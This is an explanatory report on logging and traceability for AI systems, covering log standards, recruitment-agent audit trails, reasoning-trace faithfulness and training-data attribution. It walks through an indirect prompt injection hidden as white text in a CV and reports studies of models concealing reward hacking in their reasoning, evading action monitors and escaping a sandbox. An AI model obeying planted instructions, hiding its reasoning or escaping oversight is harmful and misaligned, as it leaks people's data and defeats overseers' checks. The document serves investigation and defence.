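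CEN defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, and includes expected changes that do not happen. Recording what did not happen helps when checking human oversight. If a recruiter is supposed to review every rejection within two days and never opens one, ordinary software logs nothing. The system needs a timer that logs the missed review when the deadline passes.

CEN also makes the required level of traceability depend on the possible harm. For example, if the harm is irreversible, the provider has to keep logs long enough for someone to discover the harm and trace its cause. For the purposes of Article 12, traceability means that a provider or authority can use the logs to check that the running system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log of error messages alone would not be enough, because a system can run without errors while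 an employer uses it for something other than its intended purpose.

### Reassessing the choice

According to the ISO/IEC draft, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running, and what is important can change. EN 18229-1 therefore has a clause on continually reassessing which events to log. For example, if several applicants complained that the system penalises career breaks, the provider might start recording how the system calculated each applicant's years of experience, information it had previously discarded after scoring.

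A new type of log entry only helps from the day it is added, because the provider cannot recover values it never stored. It is therefore safer to record more during the first months of use and cut back later, as long as the provider can justify holding the extra personal data. The provider should also log each change to the logging. Otherwise, someone reading the log a year later might mistake the date the provider started recording a warning for the date the problem began.

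Logging can also vary with circumstances. The ISO/IEC draft gives the example of recording more often during a cyberattack. The draft requires the technical documentation to explain how the system handles failures, such as running out of space for the log. A CV-screening system can stop until someone frees up space, since applicants can wait an hour. Stopping a medical device could injure a patient, so its designers might let it overwrite the oldest routine entries and keep the warnings.

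### One entry from a CV-screening system

The ISO/IEC draft lists five typical parts of a log entry: a timestamp, the source, a code for the type of event, the content, and a severity level. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of the drafts by a German engineering association, adds that entries about errors should cover how the system handled the problem, including retries, fallbacks and escalation to a person. An entry for an applicant to a warehouse job might contain:

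| Field | Entry | Later question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 March 2028, 09:41:07 UTC | Did this happen before the provider fixed a known fault that afternoon? |
| Source | Scoring component, model version 3.2 | Which model scored the applicant? |
| Event type | Applicant scored | How many people did the system score that day? |
| Application number | 58213, with the name kept in a separate file | Which entries concern the person who complained? |
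| Input | Hashes of the CV and of the text extracted from it, with copies stored elsewhere | Did the software read the whole CV? |
| Job criteria | Warehouse supervisor, version 4 | What was the system looking for? |
| Output | 41 out of 100, with a cut-off of 55 | How close did the applicant come to the shortlist? |
| Warning | Medium severity, no text found on page 2 | Did the system detect a problem at the time? |
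| Error handling | One retry failed, application sent to a recruiter | What should have happened next? |

If the applicant's work history was on page 2, this entry probably explains the low score. An investigator could test that by extracting the text correctly and running it through version 3.2 with the same criteria. They would need the stored copies, because the text cannot be recovered from the hashes alone.

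The recruiter's decision belongs in a second entry with the same application number, because it happens later and in another part of the system. If that entry shows that the recruiter confirmed the rejection after four seconds, the employer will have trouble claiming that a person reviewed the CV properly.

Linking entries by time alone is risky. If the clock on the recruiter's computer runs ten minutes slow, a review done at 09:46 will appear to come before the score. The ISO/IEC draft therefore recommends that the order of entries match the order of events where technically feasible, and requires the provider to justify the accuracy of its timestamps. If the review entry included a reference to the scoring entry, the order would be clear even if both clocks were wrong.

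### What to record for an AI agent

Unlike a CV-screening system that only produces a score, an AI agent also takes actions, and the harm often comes from a sequence of actions that each look harmless. Reading a CV, saving a note and sending an email are all normal work for a recruitment agent, but together they could leak every applicant's details. The log therefore has to show how each action led to the next.

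The companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), recommends that developers record an agent's inputs, the tools it called, the parameters it gave them, and the outputs and outcomes. It also recommends keeping reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. A fuller list for a recruitment agent would be:

| What to record | Details to include | What goes wrong without it |
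|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The request, the standing instructions, and who made the request | Nobody can tell what the agent was supposed to do |
| Retrieved documents | A hash and a stored copy of the text as the model received it | Someone can change the document after the incident |
| Memory | Each note the agent wrote or read, and the task in which it did so | The trail stops at the start of the current task |
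| Tool calls | The tool, its version, the parameters and the response | An investigator sees the result but not the command |
| Approvals | Who approved the action and what the screen showed them | The approver may take the blame for something they could not see |
| Effects | Confirmation from the system that the agent changed | The agent may have reported a success that never happened |
| Delegation | Which agent passed on the work, to whom, and with what authority | Nobody can tell whose permission the second agent was using |

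Effects need their own log entries because a tool can report that it accepted a command before the command has taken effect. An email program, for example, may accept a message that the mail server then rejects, so the server's record is better evidence of what left the company. Outside systems can also keep records. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs the requests it sends to websites, so a site can check that a request came from that agent and log it.

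Approvals can fail as a safeguard even when a person grants them. Bengio and colleagues cite work by Google DeepMind on attacks that exploit approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading requests after receiving too many. They also describe an OpenAI proposal to give users a ledger of actions to check afterwards instead of asking them to approve every step. This is faster, but users may discover a harmful action only after it has happened.

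Bengio and colleagues describe a growing consensus that an agent should act explicitly on a user's behalf instead of posing as the user. The log can then show both the user who gave permission and the agent that used it. Some systems create agents that exist for only a few seconds, so each agent needs an identifier that the system never reuses. When a task passes through several agents, whoever runs the software that coordinates them is responsible for keeping the log coherent. This becomes difficult if the agents belong to different companies.

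The size of such a log depends heavily on how it stores text. At every step, an agent's model typically receives most of what came before. If a task has 200 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, saving the full input each time would take 20.1 million tokens. Saving each piece of text once, and listing the hashes of the pieces that went into each step, would preserve the same information in 200,000 tokens plus the hashes. If the agent shortens its history, the log also needs the shortened version, since that is what the model used from then on.

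### Connecting the entries

Engineers already have tools for following a task through many pieces of software. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, records each operation as a span, which has a start time, an end time, its own identifier and the identifier of the operation that called it. All the spans from one task share a trace identifier. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI add standard names for details such as the model, the number of tokens, the tool and the agent, so that products from different companies can produce comparable logs.

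The conventions treat the text of prompts and answers as optional, because it can be long and sensitive. A team that leaves the text out could see that its agent sent an email, but not what the agent read first. Many teams also keep only a sample of their traces to save money. A sample is enough to find slow software, but it will probably not include a task that somebody complains about.

Spans show which operation called which, but an investigator also needs to know where the data went. If an agent reads a CV and later sends an email, both operations may appear side by side under the same task, with nothing to show that text from the CV influenced the email. PROV-AGENT, which Souza and colleagues published in 2025, addresses this by extending the W3C vocabulary of entities, activities and agents. It treats model calls and tool calls as activities, and prompts and responses as entities. An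 investigator can then follow the links from an email to the model response that requested it, and from that response to everything in the prompt.

The two approaches work well together. Spans are easy to collect automatically, while provenance links require the agent's software to record which pieces of text it put into each prompt. Recording this while building the prompt is much easier than reconstructing it afterwards.

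### An instruction hidden in a CV

Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers can hijack an agent through indirect prompt injection, which means putting instructions in material that the agent will read. Suppose an applicant adds a line of white text to a CV. A recruiter sees a blank space, but the software extracts the line along with everything else. It tells the agent to save a note that company policy requires a copy of every shortlist to go to a certain outside address. The agent obeys, and the log records:

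| Entry | Time | Event | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday 10:02 | Request | Recruiter A asks for a summary of new applications |
| 2 | Monday 10:03 | Document read | CV 58213, with its hash and extracted text |
| 3 | Monday 10:03 | Model call | Used entries 1 and 2, produced a summary and a note |
| 4 | Monday 10:03 | Memory write | Note 9, from entry 3, about copying shortlists |
| 5 | Tuesday 15:20 | Request | Recruiter B asks the agent to send a shortlist to a manager |
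| 6 | Tuesday 15:20 | Memory read | Note 9 |
| 7 | Tuesday 15:21 | Model call | Used entries 5 and 6, produced an email to two addresses |
| 8 | Tuesday 15:21 | Delegation | The agent passes the email to a mail agent, on behalf of recruiter B |
| 9 | Tuesday 15:22 | Approval | Recruiter B approves, on a screen that shows only the first address |
| 10 | Tuesday 15:22 | Tool call | The mail agent sends the shortlist to both addresses |
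| 11 | Tuesday 15:22 | Effect | The mail server confirms that it delivered both copies |

On Friday, an applicant complains about a suspicious call from someone who knew the applicant was on the shortlist. An investigator searches for emails containing the shortlist and finds entry 11, then traces it back through the tool call and the delegation to the model call in entry 7. That call had two inputs. Recruiter B's request named only the manager, so the outside address must have come from elsewhere, and it appears in note 9.

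The investigator traces the note to Monday's model call, whose inputs were recruiter A's request and CV 58213, then opens the stored text and finds the instruction. If the applicant has since replaced the CV with a clean one, the hashes will differ, and the investigator can show that the agent read the earlier file.

The investigator then searches forwards from note 9 to find every other task that used it. Those tasks may have leaked more shortlists. Deleting the CV would not stop the leak, because the note would still be in the agent's memory. A search for other documents containing the same address could show whether the attacker had sent more than one application.

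Small gaps in the log would lead to a different conclusion. If the system had not recorded memory, Tuesday's entries would show a model adding an unknown address for no apparent reason, and the investigator might conclude it was a random error. If the log held only an on-screen image of the CV, the white text would be invisible there too. Without a record of what the approval screen showed, recruiter B would appear to have knowingly sent the shortlist to a stranger.

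Storing all this text also makes the log a target. Bengio and colleagues note Google's warning that logs can contain sensitive inputs and tool parameters, and so need their own protection. Here the log contains copies of the CVs and the shortlist, which the attacker wanted. It also contains the hidden instruction, so an investigator who asks another AI agent to summarise the log could expose that agent to the same attack.

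The cause is fairly clear here because the outside address appears in one CV and nowhere else. A vaguer instruction would be harder to trace. Suppose the white text had told the agent to describe this applicant as an outstanding leader, and the summary did so. The log would show that the instruction was in the prompt, but the visible part of the CV might have led to the same description. The investigator could run the model many times with and without the hidden line and compare the summaries. This would show whether the line tends to change the summaries, but not whether it did so on Monday.

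## Recording a model's reasoning and internal states

An investigator could not tell from the event log whether the hidden instruction to praise an applicant changed the recruitment agent's summary. Finding out requires a record of how the model used its inputs. The provider could save the model's reasoning trace or its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Anyone can read a reasoning trace, but it may omit something that affected the summary. Activations omit much less, but they take up far more space and nobody can read them without further analysis.

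### What a reasoning trace contains

Developers train many current models to write a trace, also called a chain of thought, because it helps with hard problems. The trace can affect the answer because a model generates each new token based on the text before it. If the recruitment agent writes "the CV asks me to call this applicant an outstanding leader, so I will", that sentence becomes part of the input for the summary. Finding it in the trace would give an investigator good evidence that the model detected the instruction.

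Another model can also search the traces. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI study from March 2025, used GPT-4o to check a stronger model's traces for reward hacking (earning a high score by cheating at the task). Reading the traces could be far more effective than looking only at actions and outputs.

A model can reason in its internal layers without writing anything down. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), recommended monitoring the reasoning that models do write down but warned that its usefulness may be fragile.

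*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposed scoring traces on legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the trace contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer). Several frontier models scored highly. However, a trace could score well on both measures and still mislead, because a model may write a sound argument for an answer it chose for another reason.

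### Tests with planted hints

Researchers call a reasoning trace faithful if it discloses what influenced the answer. In 2025, Anthropic tested the faithfulness of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 by adding six types of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint influenced the answer, the trace mentioned it 25% of the time for Claude and 39% for DeepSeek. Claude's unfaithful traces tended to be longer than its faithful ones. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises and extends this experiment.

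Young ran a similar test on 12 models with published weights:

1. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint.
2. It answered them again with a hint pointing to a randomly chosen wrong answer.
3. If the model switched to that answer, Young counted the hint as an influence.
4. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the trace relied on the hint or merely mentioned it.

Across 10,276 influenced answers, 69.7% of the traces acknowledged the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. The rate also varied with the type of hint.

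| What the hint told the model | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Tags in the question give this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The table omits the sixth hint, which only changed the order of the options. The models disclosed hints about rule-breaking more often than hints that applied ordinary social pressure. This is a problem for the bank because a customer might well tell BankGPT "you said last week that I'd qualify". If that remark changed the answer, the trace might not show it.

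The measured rate at which models acknowledge hints depends heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since, and that the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. On the same 10,276 answers, a keyword search backed by a panel of three models gave 82.6% instead of 69.7%. For the professor hint, the keyword method gave 97.3% because it counted any trace that mentioned the professor's opinion.

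A deployer who logs only the final answer will miss much more than one who also logs the reasoning trace. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) used a keyword search to examine 10,506 cases in which a model's answer followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, the trace mentioned the hint but the answer did not. In 11.8%, neither mentioned it.

### Omissions in more realistic settings

An agent often picks up a preference from a document or tool without anyone stating it as an instruction. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) tested 15 models with preferences that came through either the user's message or a tool. In 26 of 30 comparisons, the models were more likely to follow a preference without recording the decision when the text implied the preference rather than stating it. Making OpenAI's GPT-OSS models reason for longer increased disclosure but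 did not close the gap.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) examined which steps in a reasoning trace affect the model's answer. Adding a cue that suggested an answer left the number of steps about the same, but far fewer of them affected the result. Someone reading such a trace would see a normal argument that had little to do with the model's answer.

Unfaithful traces also occur without planted cues. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations by changing a model's input and checking whether its behaviour changed as the explanation implied. The tests found traces that left out important parts of a decision. The paper also cites earlier work in which a model could answer "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and whether Y is greater than X.

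An investigator should therefore treat a trace as a source of leads. Even if the hidden instruction doesn't appear in the recruitment agent's trace, the investigator should compare summaries written with and without the instruction, because in Young's experiment the hint went unacknowledged in 10% to 60% of influenced traces, depending on the model.

### The Gemini 4 Argon training run

Training can make these omissions more common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. In a coding task, a shortcut might be a program that recognises the test and prints the expected result without doing the calculation. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from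 11.2% to 36.4%.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26% while mentions of cheating in the reasoning traces fell, so anyone counting only the mentions would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the drop.

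Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, 112 of them silently. If the 26% rise reflects the true number of shortcuts, the model would take 1,260 by the end, about 459 of them silently, or roughly four times as many silent shortcuts as at the start.

Designers who want to rely on a record later need to keep it out of the training reward. When developers find cheating in a trace, they can fix the test that allowed it. If they instead penalise the model for what the trace shows, the model can improve its score either by cheating less or by writing about it less, and the second may be easier to learn.

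*CoT Monitoring* found that mild pressure from a monitor of reasoning traces could produce more capable and better-behaved agents, which is an argument for using traces in training. Under stronger pressure, however, the agents learned to hide their intentions and kept cheating. A developer would have trouble telling from the traces when the pressure had become too strong, because the traces look alike whether an agent is hiding its cheating or not cheating at all.

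Keeping reasoning traces out of the reward takes constant checking. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed traces to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and a separate, much smaller one had also affected Opus 4.6.

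Redwood Research suggests inspecting 100 random samples of what the scoring program receives. If 8% of the samples contain a trace, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.92^100, or 99.98%. The smaller error affected fewer than one sample in 10,000, so this inspection would have had less than a 1% chance of finding it. A more thorough test is to change only the trace in many stored episodes and recalculate the scores. If a score changes by more than its normal random variation, the trace is affecting it.

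Passing these tests does not guarantee that training did not affect the traces. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspects that the accidents were not the main reason Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's. Greenblatt guesses that the models do not sharply separate reasoning from answers, so training on the answers also changes how they reason. Providers could help later investigators by recording which text the scoring program received in each training environment.

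### Models that need to write less

OpenAI reported in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) that models had little control over what they wrote in a trace. OpenAI found this reassuring because a model with poor control would have trouble hiding its plans. In October, however, Cheng pointed out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control than any current model. Nobody had noticed this when Gemini 3.1 Pro came out because the test did not exist yet.

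By November, OpenAI was less optimistic about monitoring models through their reasoning traces. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that are better at predicting text can also solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its trace. OpenAI treats both abilities as imperfect measures of monitorability, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor this way.

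AISI measured the change in monitorability in its tests of unreleased models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working. The best earlier model managed problems that would take about six minutes.

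A blank trace no longer shows that a model did little reasoning. Recent models got better at omitting content from their traces when researchers told them to. Long tasks still leave more evidence, because the models struggled to keep omitting content over traces of tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models omit content in ordinary use.

### Whether to log the traces

The companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus recommends logging an agent's reasoning traces, which would show how the agent divided up its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced it. A rejected plan usually leaves no other evidence, because the agent never calls a tool to carry it out. In *Suspicious Minds*, Winter (2026) makes the broader legal argument that AI undermines accountability when people cannot monitor it.

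The AISI study also shows the risk of monitoring actions alone. Researchers had models try to escape from a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of all rounds, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of them. The Mythos model tested was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

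Reasoning traces are unstable, which is one objection to logging them. The same question can produce a different trace each time, and a new version of a model may disclose less than the old one, so an auditor can't treat traces from different versions as directly comparable. But the instability is also a reason to save the original trace, since running the model again may not reproduce it.

Privacy is a stronger objection to recording a model's reasoning. An agent reviewing a CV might write in its reasoning trace that a two-year gap suggests illness, then leave this out of its summary. An employer that logs the trace then holds a guess about the applicant's health that it never asked for. The trace therefore needs stricter access controls than the rest of the log.

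Providers' terms can also prevent a deployer from logging the raw trace. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a summary instead of the full trace, partly to protect its competitive advantage. A summary may omit the sentence an investigator needs. The provider could keep the raw trace and give the deployer a hash of it when the trace is generated. If a complaint led to an investigation, the deployer could use the hash to check that the provider had handed over the original text.

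Logging reasoning traces makes sense for agents that can cause serious harm, as long as an investigator also has records of the agent's inputs and actions. It is harder to justify for a tool that drafts routine emails, where the privacy loss is similar but the traces will rarely matter.

### How much space activations take

Activations include reasoning that the model never writes down. Suppose a model has 80 layers and each passes on 8,192 numbers per token, as in Llama 3.1 70B. At two bytes per number, this comes to

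80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes,

or about 1.3 megabytes per token. Storing the token itself takes about four bytes.

| What the provider saves | Tokens | Text | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1,000 | 4 kilobytes | 1.3 gigabytes |
| The 200-step agent task described earlier | 200,000 | 0.8 megabytes | 262 gigabytes |
| A million answers | 1 billion | 4 gigabytes | 1.3 petabytes |

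The agent task alone would take nearly twice as much space as the model's weights. These figures also leave out the intermediate numbers inside each layer.

For most purposes, a provider can keep the exact tokens and the model's weights instead of storing activations. Running the saved tokens through the same model reproduces the activations, apart from small rounding differences. The saved tokens have to include the raw trace and any standing instructions, because a missing sentence would change every activation after it. A provider that has deleted the model cannot reproduce the activations, and neither can a deployer who only has access to the model over the internet.

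### Probes and learned features

A probe turns a model's activations at a token into a score for one property, such as whether the model is being deceptive. To build one, researchers record the activations on examples with and without the property. They then fit a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum is high when the property is present and low when it is absent. If a layer had only three activations, 2, −1 and 3, and the probe's weights were 0.5, 1 and 0.2, the score would be 1 − 1 + 0.6 = 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would flag that token.

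Storing ten probe scores at two bytes each takes 20 bytes per token instead of 1.3 megabytes. The log also needs the probe's version, layer and threshold, since a score of 0.6 cannot be interpreted without them. According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), probes are the first layer of the company's internal monitoring. The later layers are a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, and people handle the response.

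Probes can be accurate in controlled tests. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research reported AUCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for a deception probe on Llama 3.3 70B, where guessing would give 0.5. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95–99% of deceptive answers in their test sets. But if only 100 of a million answers were deceptive, the probe would flag about 10,000 honest answers along with nearly all the deceptive ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged answers would be deceptive. Probes are therefore better for choosing which answers to investigate than for proving that an answer was deceptive.

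A probe may also pick up the wrong property. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) examines a related technique, which adjusts a model's activations to make it acknowledge hints. The researchers caution that the adjustment may only draw attention to one particular hint, without making the model more open in general. In Gemma-3 12B, the results followed the accuracy of a probe, but this pattern did not hold across models. A provider would need to retest its probes after every model update.

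Learned features are patterns in a model's activations that together cover more than one property. To find them, researchers train a second network, usually a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each layer's activations from a large dictionary of patterns, using only a few at a time. People or other models then label the patterns from the text that triggers them. If the dictionary has 65,536 entries and 50 are active for a token, storing each active entry's number and strength in four bytes takes 200 bytes per layer, compared with 16,384 bytes for the full activations.

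An investigator could search these features for something nobody had built a probe for, such as a pattern that responds to flattery. But the second network loses some information when it rebuilds the activations, and a feature label based on a few examples can be wrong. In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers built on learned features with simpler methods on 113 datasets and found that the features gave no consistent advantage. Probes are therefore the better choice when the provider already knows what it wants to look for.

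A provider could save probe scores for every answer and full activations only for the answers it flags. If it flagged 1% of a million answers, the activations would take about 13 terabytes instead of 1.3 petabytes. It would also need to save activations for a small random sample of the other answers, to find out what the probes missed. It would have to keep the probe scores out of the training reward, because a model could learn to avoid a probe just as Google's model learned to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning.

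## Tracing an output back to training data

Suppose BankGPT wrongly tells a customer that an adjustable mortgage rate can never rise by more than two percentage points a year. The bank's reviewers can ask which source the software showed the model, which training text matches the sentence, and which training examples made the model more likely to write it. The answers may differ. The software may have shown the model the correct terms, the sentence may appear word for word on a comparison website, and the model may have learned the idea from thousands of other pages about mortgages.

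### Citing retrieved sources

In retrieval with citations, the system retrieves passages from the web or a document collection, and the model marks which passage supports each claim in its answer. A reviewer can look up the retrieved passages in the event log. The citations are less reliable than the log because the model usually writes them along with the rest of the answer.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports, then opened each cited page and had a language model judge whether it supported the claim. For the 11 frontier models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the claims. More searching lowered the share of supported claims. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, that share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80%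 to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

These figures may be somewhat harsh because the test applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it and counted uncertain cases as failures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, and another on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. Newer models have replaced most of those tested, but a reviewer still has to open the cited page to check a citation.

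AI research systems introduce many errors when they combine their notes. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three open-source systems in which several agents search, summarise and write. They used an automated checker to compare sampled sentences with the input given to the agent that wrote them. Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9–14.9% of sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q, an agent that summarised all the results of a search made mistakes in 62%. The lead agent, which assembled the final report, introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's reports. About 31% of the lead agent's errors were claims that its inputs did not fully support, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations. The checker agreed with human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

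A correct citation doesn't show where the model got the claim. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) found that ChatGPT cited only pages that its own searches had returned, but that the model's existing knowledge influenced what it searched for, which pages it preferred and which brands it named. The model may therefore state something it learned in training and cite a page that happens to agree. The list of citations can also be incomplete, since *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) points to evidence that systems visit pages they don't cite.

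### Finding matching text with OLMoTrace

If none of the retrieved passages contains the false sentence about mortgage rates, the reviewers could search the training data for it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the Allen Institute's open models. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, it searches all 3.2 billion training documents, which contain 4.6 trillion tokens.

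Reading that much text for every answer would take far too long, so the tool prepares an index in advance. The index lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow. Suppose the training text were just "rates may rise and fall". The sorted list would be:

- and fall
- fall
- may rise and fall
- rates may rise and fall
- rise and fall

If an answer contains "may rise quickly", the tool looks up where that phrase would go in the list, which is just after "may rise and fall". The longest match must be with one of the two neighbouring entries, so one lookup is enough to find "may rise".

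OLMoTrace then processes an answer in five steps:

1. It looks up the text from every position in the answer and keeps the longest matches. A match can't continue past the end of a sentence or begin or end partway through a word.
2. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest results, which tend to be long and unusual. It keeps one match for every 20 tokens, so an answer of 458 tokens gives up to 23.
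3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping matches, and excerpts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the question and answer, and highlights the matches in the answer.

The first three steps, which need the most computation, took an average of 4.46 seconds per answer in a test on 98 conversations with answers averaging 458 tokens.

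Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as a cause of the answer or as evidence that the answer is true. In one of their examples, a model solves a competition problem by calculating that there are 210 ways to choose 4 items from 10, and the same calculation appears in its training data. The model may have copied the calculation from that document, or it may have learned the method from other problems and would have written the same line anyway. For a common sentence, the tool shows only ten of the documents that contain it, and removing any one of them from the training data might not change the output.

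A search for matching text can also miss the training data that influenced an output, because the model can reword what it learned. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. The tool did well on passages of seven tokens, but on passages longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points below a rival on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranked. Each new name breaks the match into short fragments that many files share.

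A match shows that the text was in the training data, which is often what a rights holder wants to know. But it may not identify the original publisher, because removing duplicates can leave only another site's copy.

### Predicting the effect of removing an example

To find out whether a page in the training data changed a model's answer, one could retrain the model without that page and compare the two answers. Doing this for each of billions of pages is impractical. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted from statistics to deep learning in 2017, estimate the effect of removing a page without retraining the model.

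For a model with a single adjustable number, θ, the formula takes five steps:

1. Training chooses the θ with the lowest average loss over n examples, where loss measures how badly the model fits an example. At the lowest point, the slope of the average loss is zero.
2. Now give one example a little extra weight, ε. If the slope of that example's loss is g, this adds εg to the total slope.
3. θ has to move until the total slope is zero again. If the average loss has curvature H, moving θ by a small amount Δ changes the slope by about HΔ. So HΔ + εg ≈ 0, and Δ ≈ −εg/H.
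4. Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing one means setting ε to −1/n. This gives Δ ≈ g/(nH).
5. If the output changes by q for each unit that θ moves, then

change in output ≈ q × g / (n × H).

A real model has many weights, so q and g become lists with one slope per weight. H becomes a table of curvatures, called the Hessian, and dividing by H becomes multiplying by its inverse. An example scores highly if it pushed the weights in a direction that strongly affects the output.

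Suppose the model is a single number, θ, fitted to 2, 4 and 9, with a loss of ½(θ − x)² for each value x. The best fit is the mean, 5. For the value 9, the slope of the loss is 5 − 9 = −4. The curvature is 1, and the output is θ, so q is also 1. The formula predicts that removing the 9 will change the output by −4/3, or about −1.33. The mean of 2 and 4 is 3, so the true change is −2.

The formula underestimates the change because it assumes that removing one example barely alters the average. This is nearly true when the dataset has 100 copies of each value. The formula predicts that removing a single 9 will change the mean by −4/300, or −0.01333, and the true change is −4/299, or −0.01338. But if all 100 nines are removed, the error is as large as it was originally. The individual predictions add up to −1.33, while the mean again falls by 2. So a larger dataset makes the formula more accurate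 for removing one example, but not for removing a group that makes up a large share of the data.

### Approximating influence in large models

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights. Even for GPT-2, with 124 million weights, that is about 15 quadrillion entries, so developers have to simplify the Hessian.

The simplest method ignores curvature and checks whether the training example and the output push the weights in similar directions. TrackStar compresses the slopes and estimates the curvature from the compressed versions. K-FAC handles layers separately and replaces each layer's curvature table with two smaller ones. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this reduces the total number of entries from about 280 trillion to about 34 million.

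All of these methods start from the finished model and assume that training reached the lowest point of the loss. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues note in *Under the Influence* (2026) that neural networks usually violate this assumption, because developers rarely train them until they stop improving and the lowest point may not be unique.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids the assumption by following the training run itself. It treats the weight given to each training example as an adjustable number. Starting from the output, it works backwards through every training step, loading the saved state and batch and calculating how each example affected the output through that step. This gives the exact slope of the output with respect to each weight, but the method still predicts the effect of removing an example by extending a straight line. In the example with three numbers, it would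 also give −1.33.

Working backwards from an output to the training data takes about three to five times as much computation as training the model, and has to be repeated for each output. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation by tracing mixtures of outputs and estimating each output's scores from the results. This method needed only 50 or 100 backward passes, each paired with an extra forward pass, for 500 outputs, but it lost much of the accuracy.

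Newer software can run some of the simpler methods on large models. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this for models of up to 110 billion parameters, using four Nvidia H200 chips. But each run scored only 512 training sequences of 512 tokens each, while OLMoTrace searches about 18 million times as much training data. The accuracy tests covered only models of up to 7 billion parameters.

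### Testing attribution by retraining

The usual test compares the predictions with models that researchers have actually retrained:

1. Choose many random groups of training examples, each perhaps 1% of the data.
2. Retrain the model once without each group, and record how the output changes.
3. Add up the attribution scores of the examples in each group to predict the change.
4. Rank the groups by predicted change and by true change, and calculate the correlation between the rankings.

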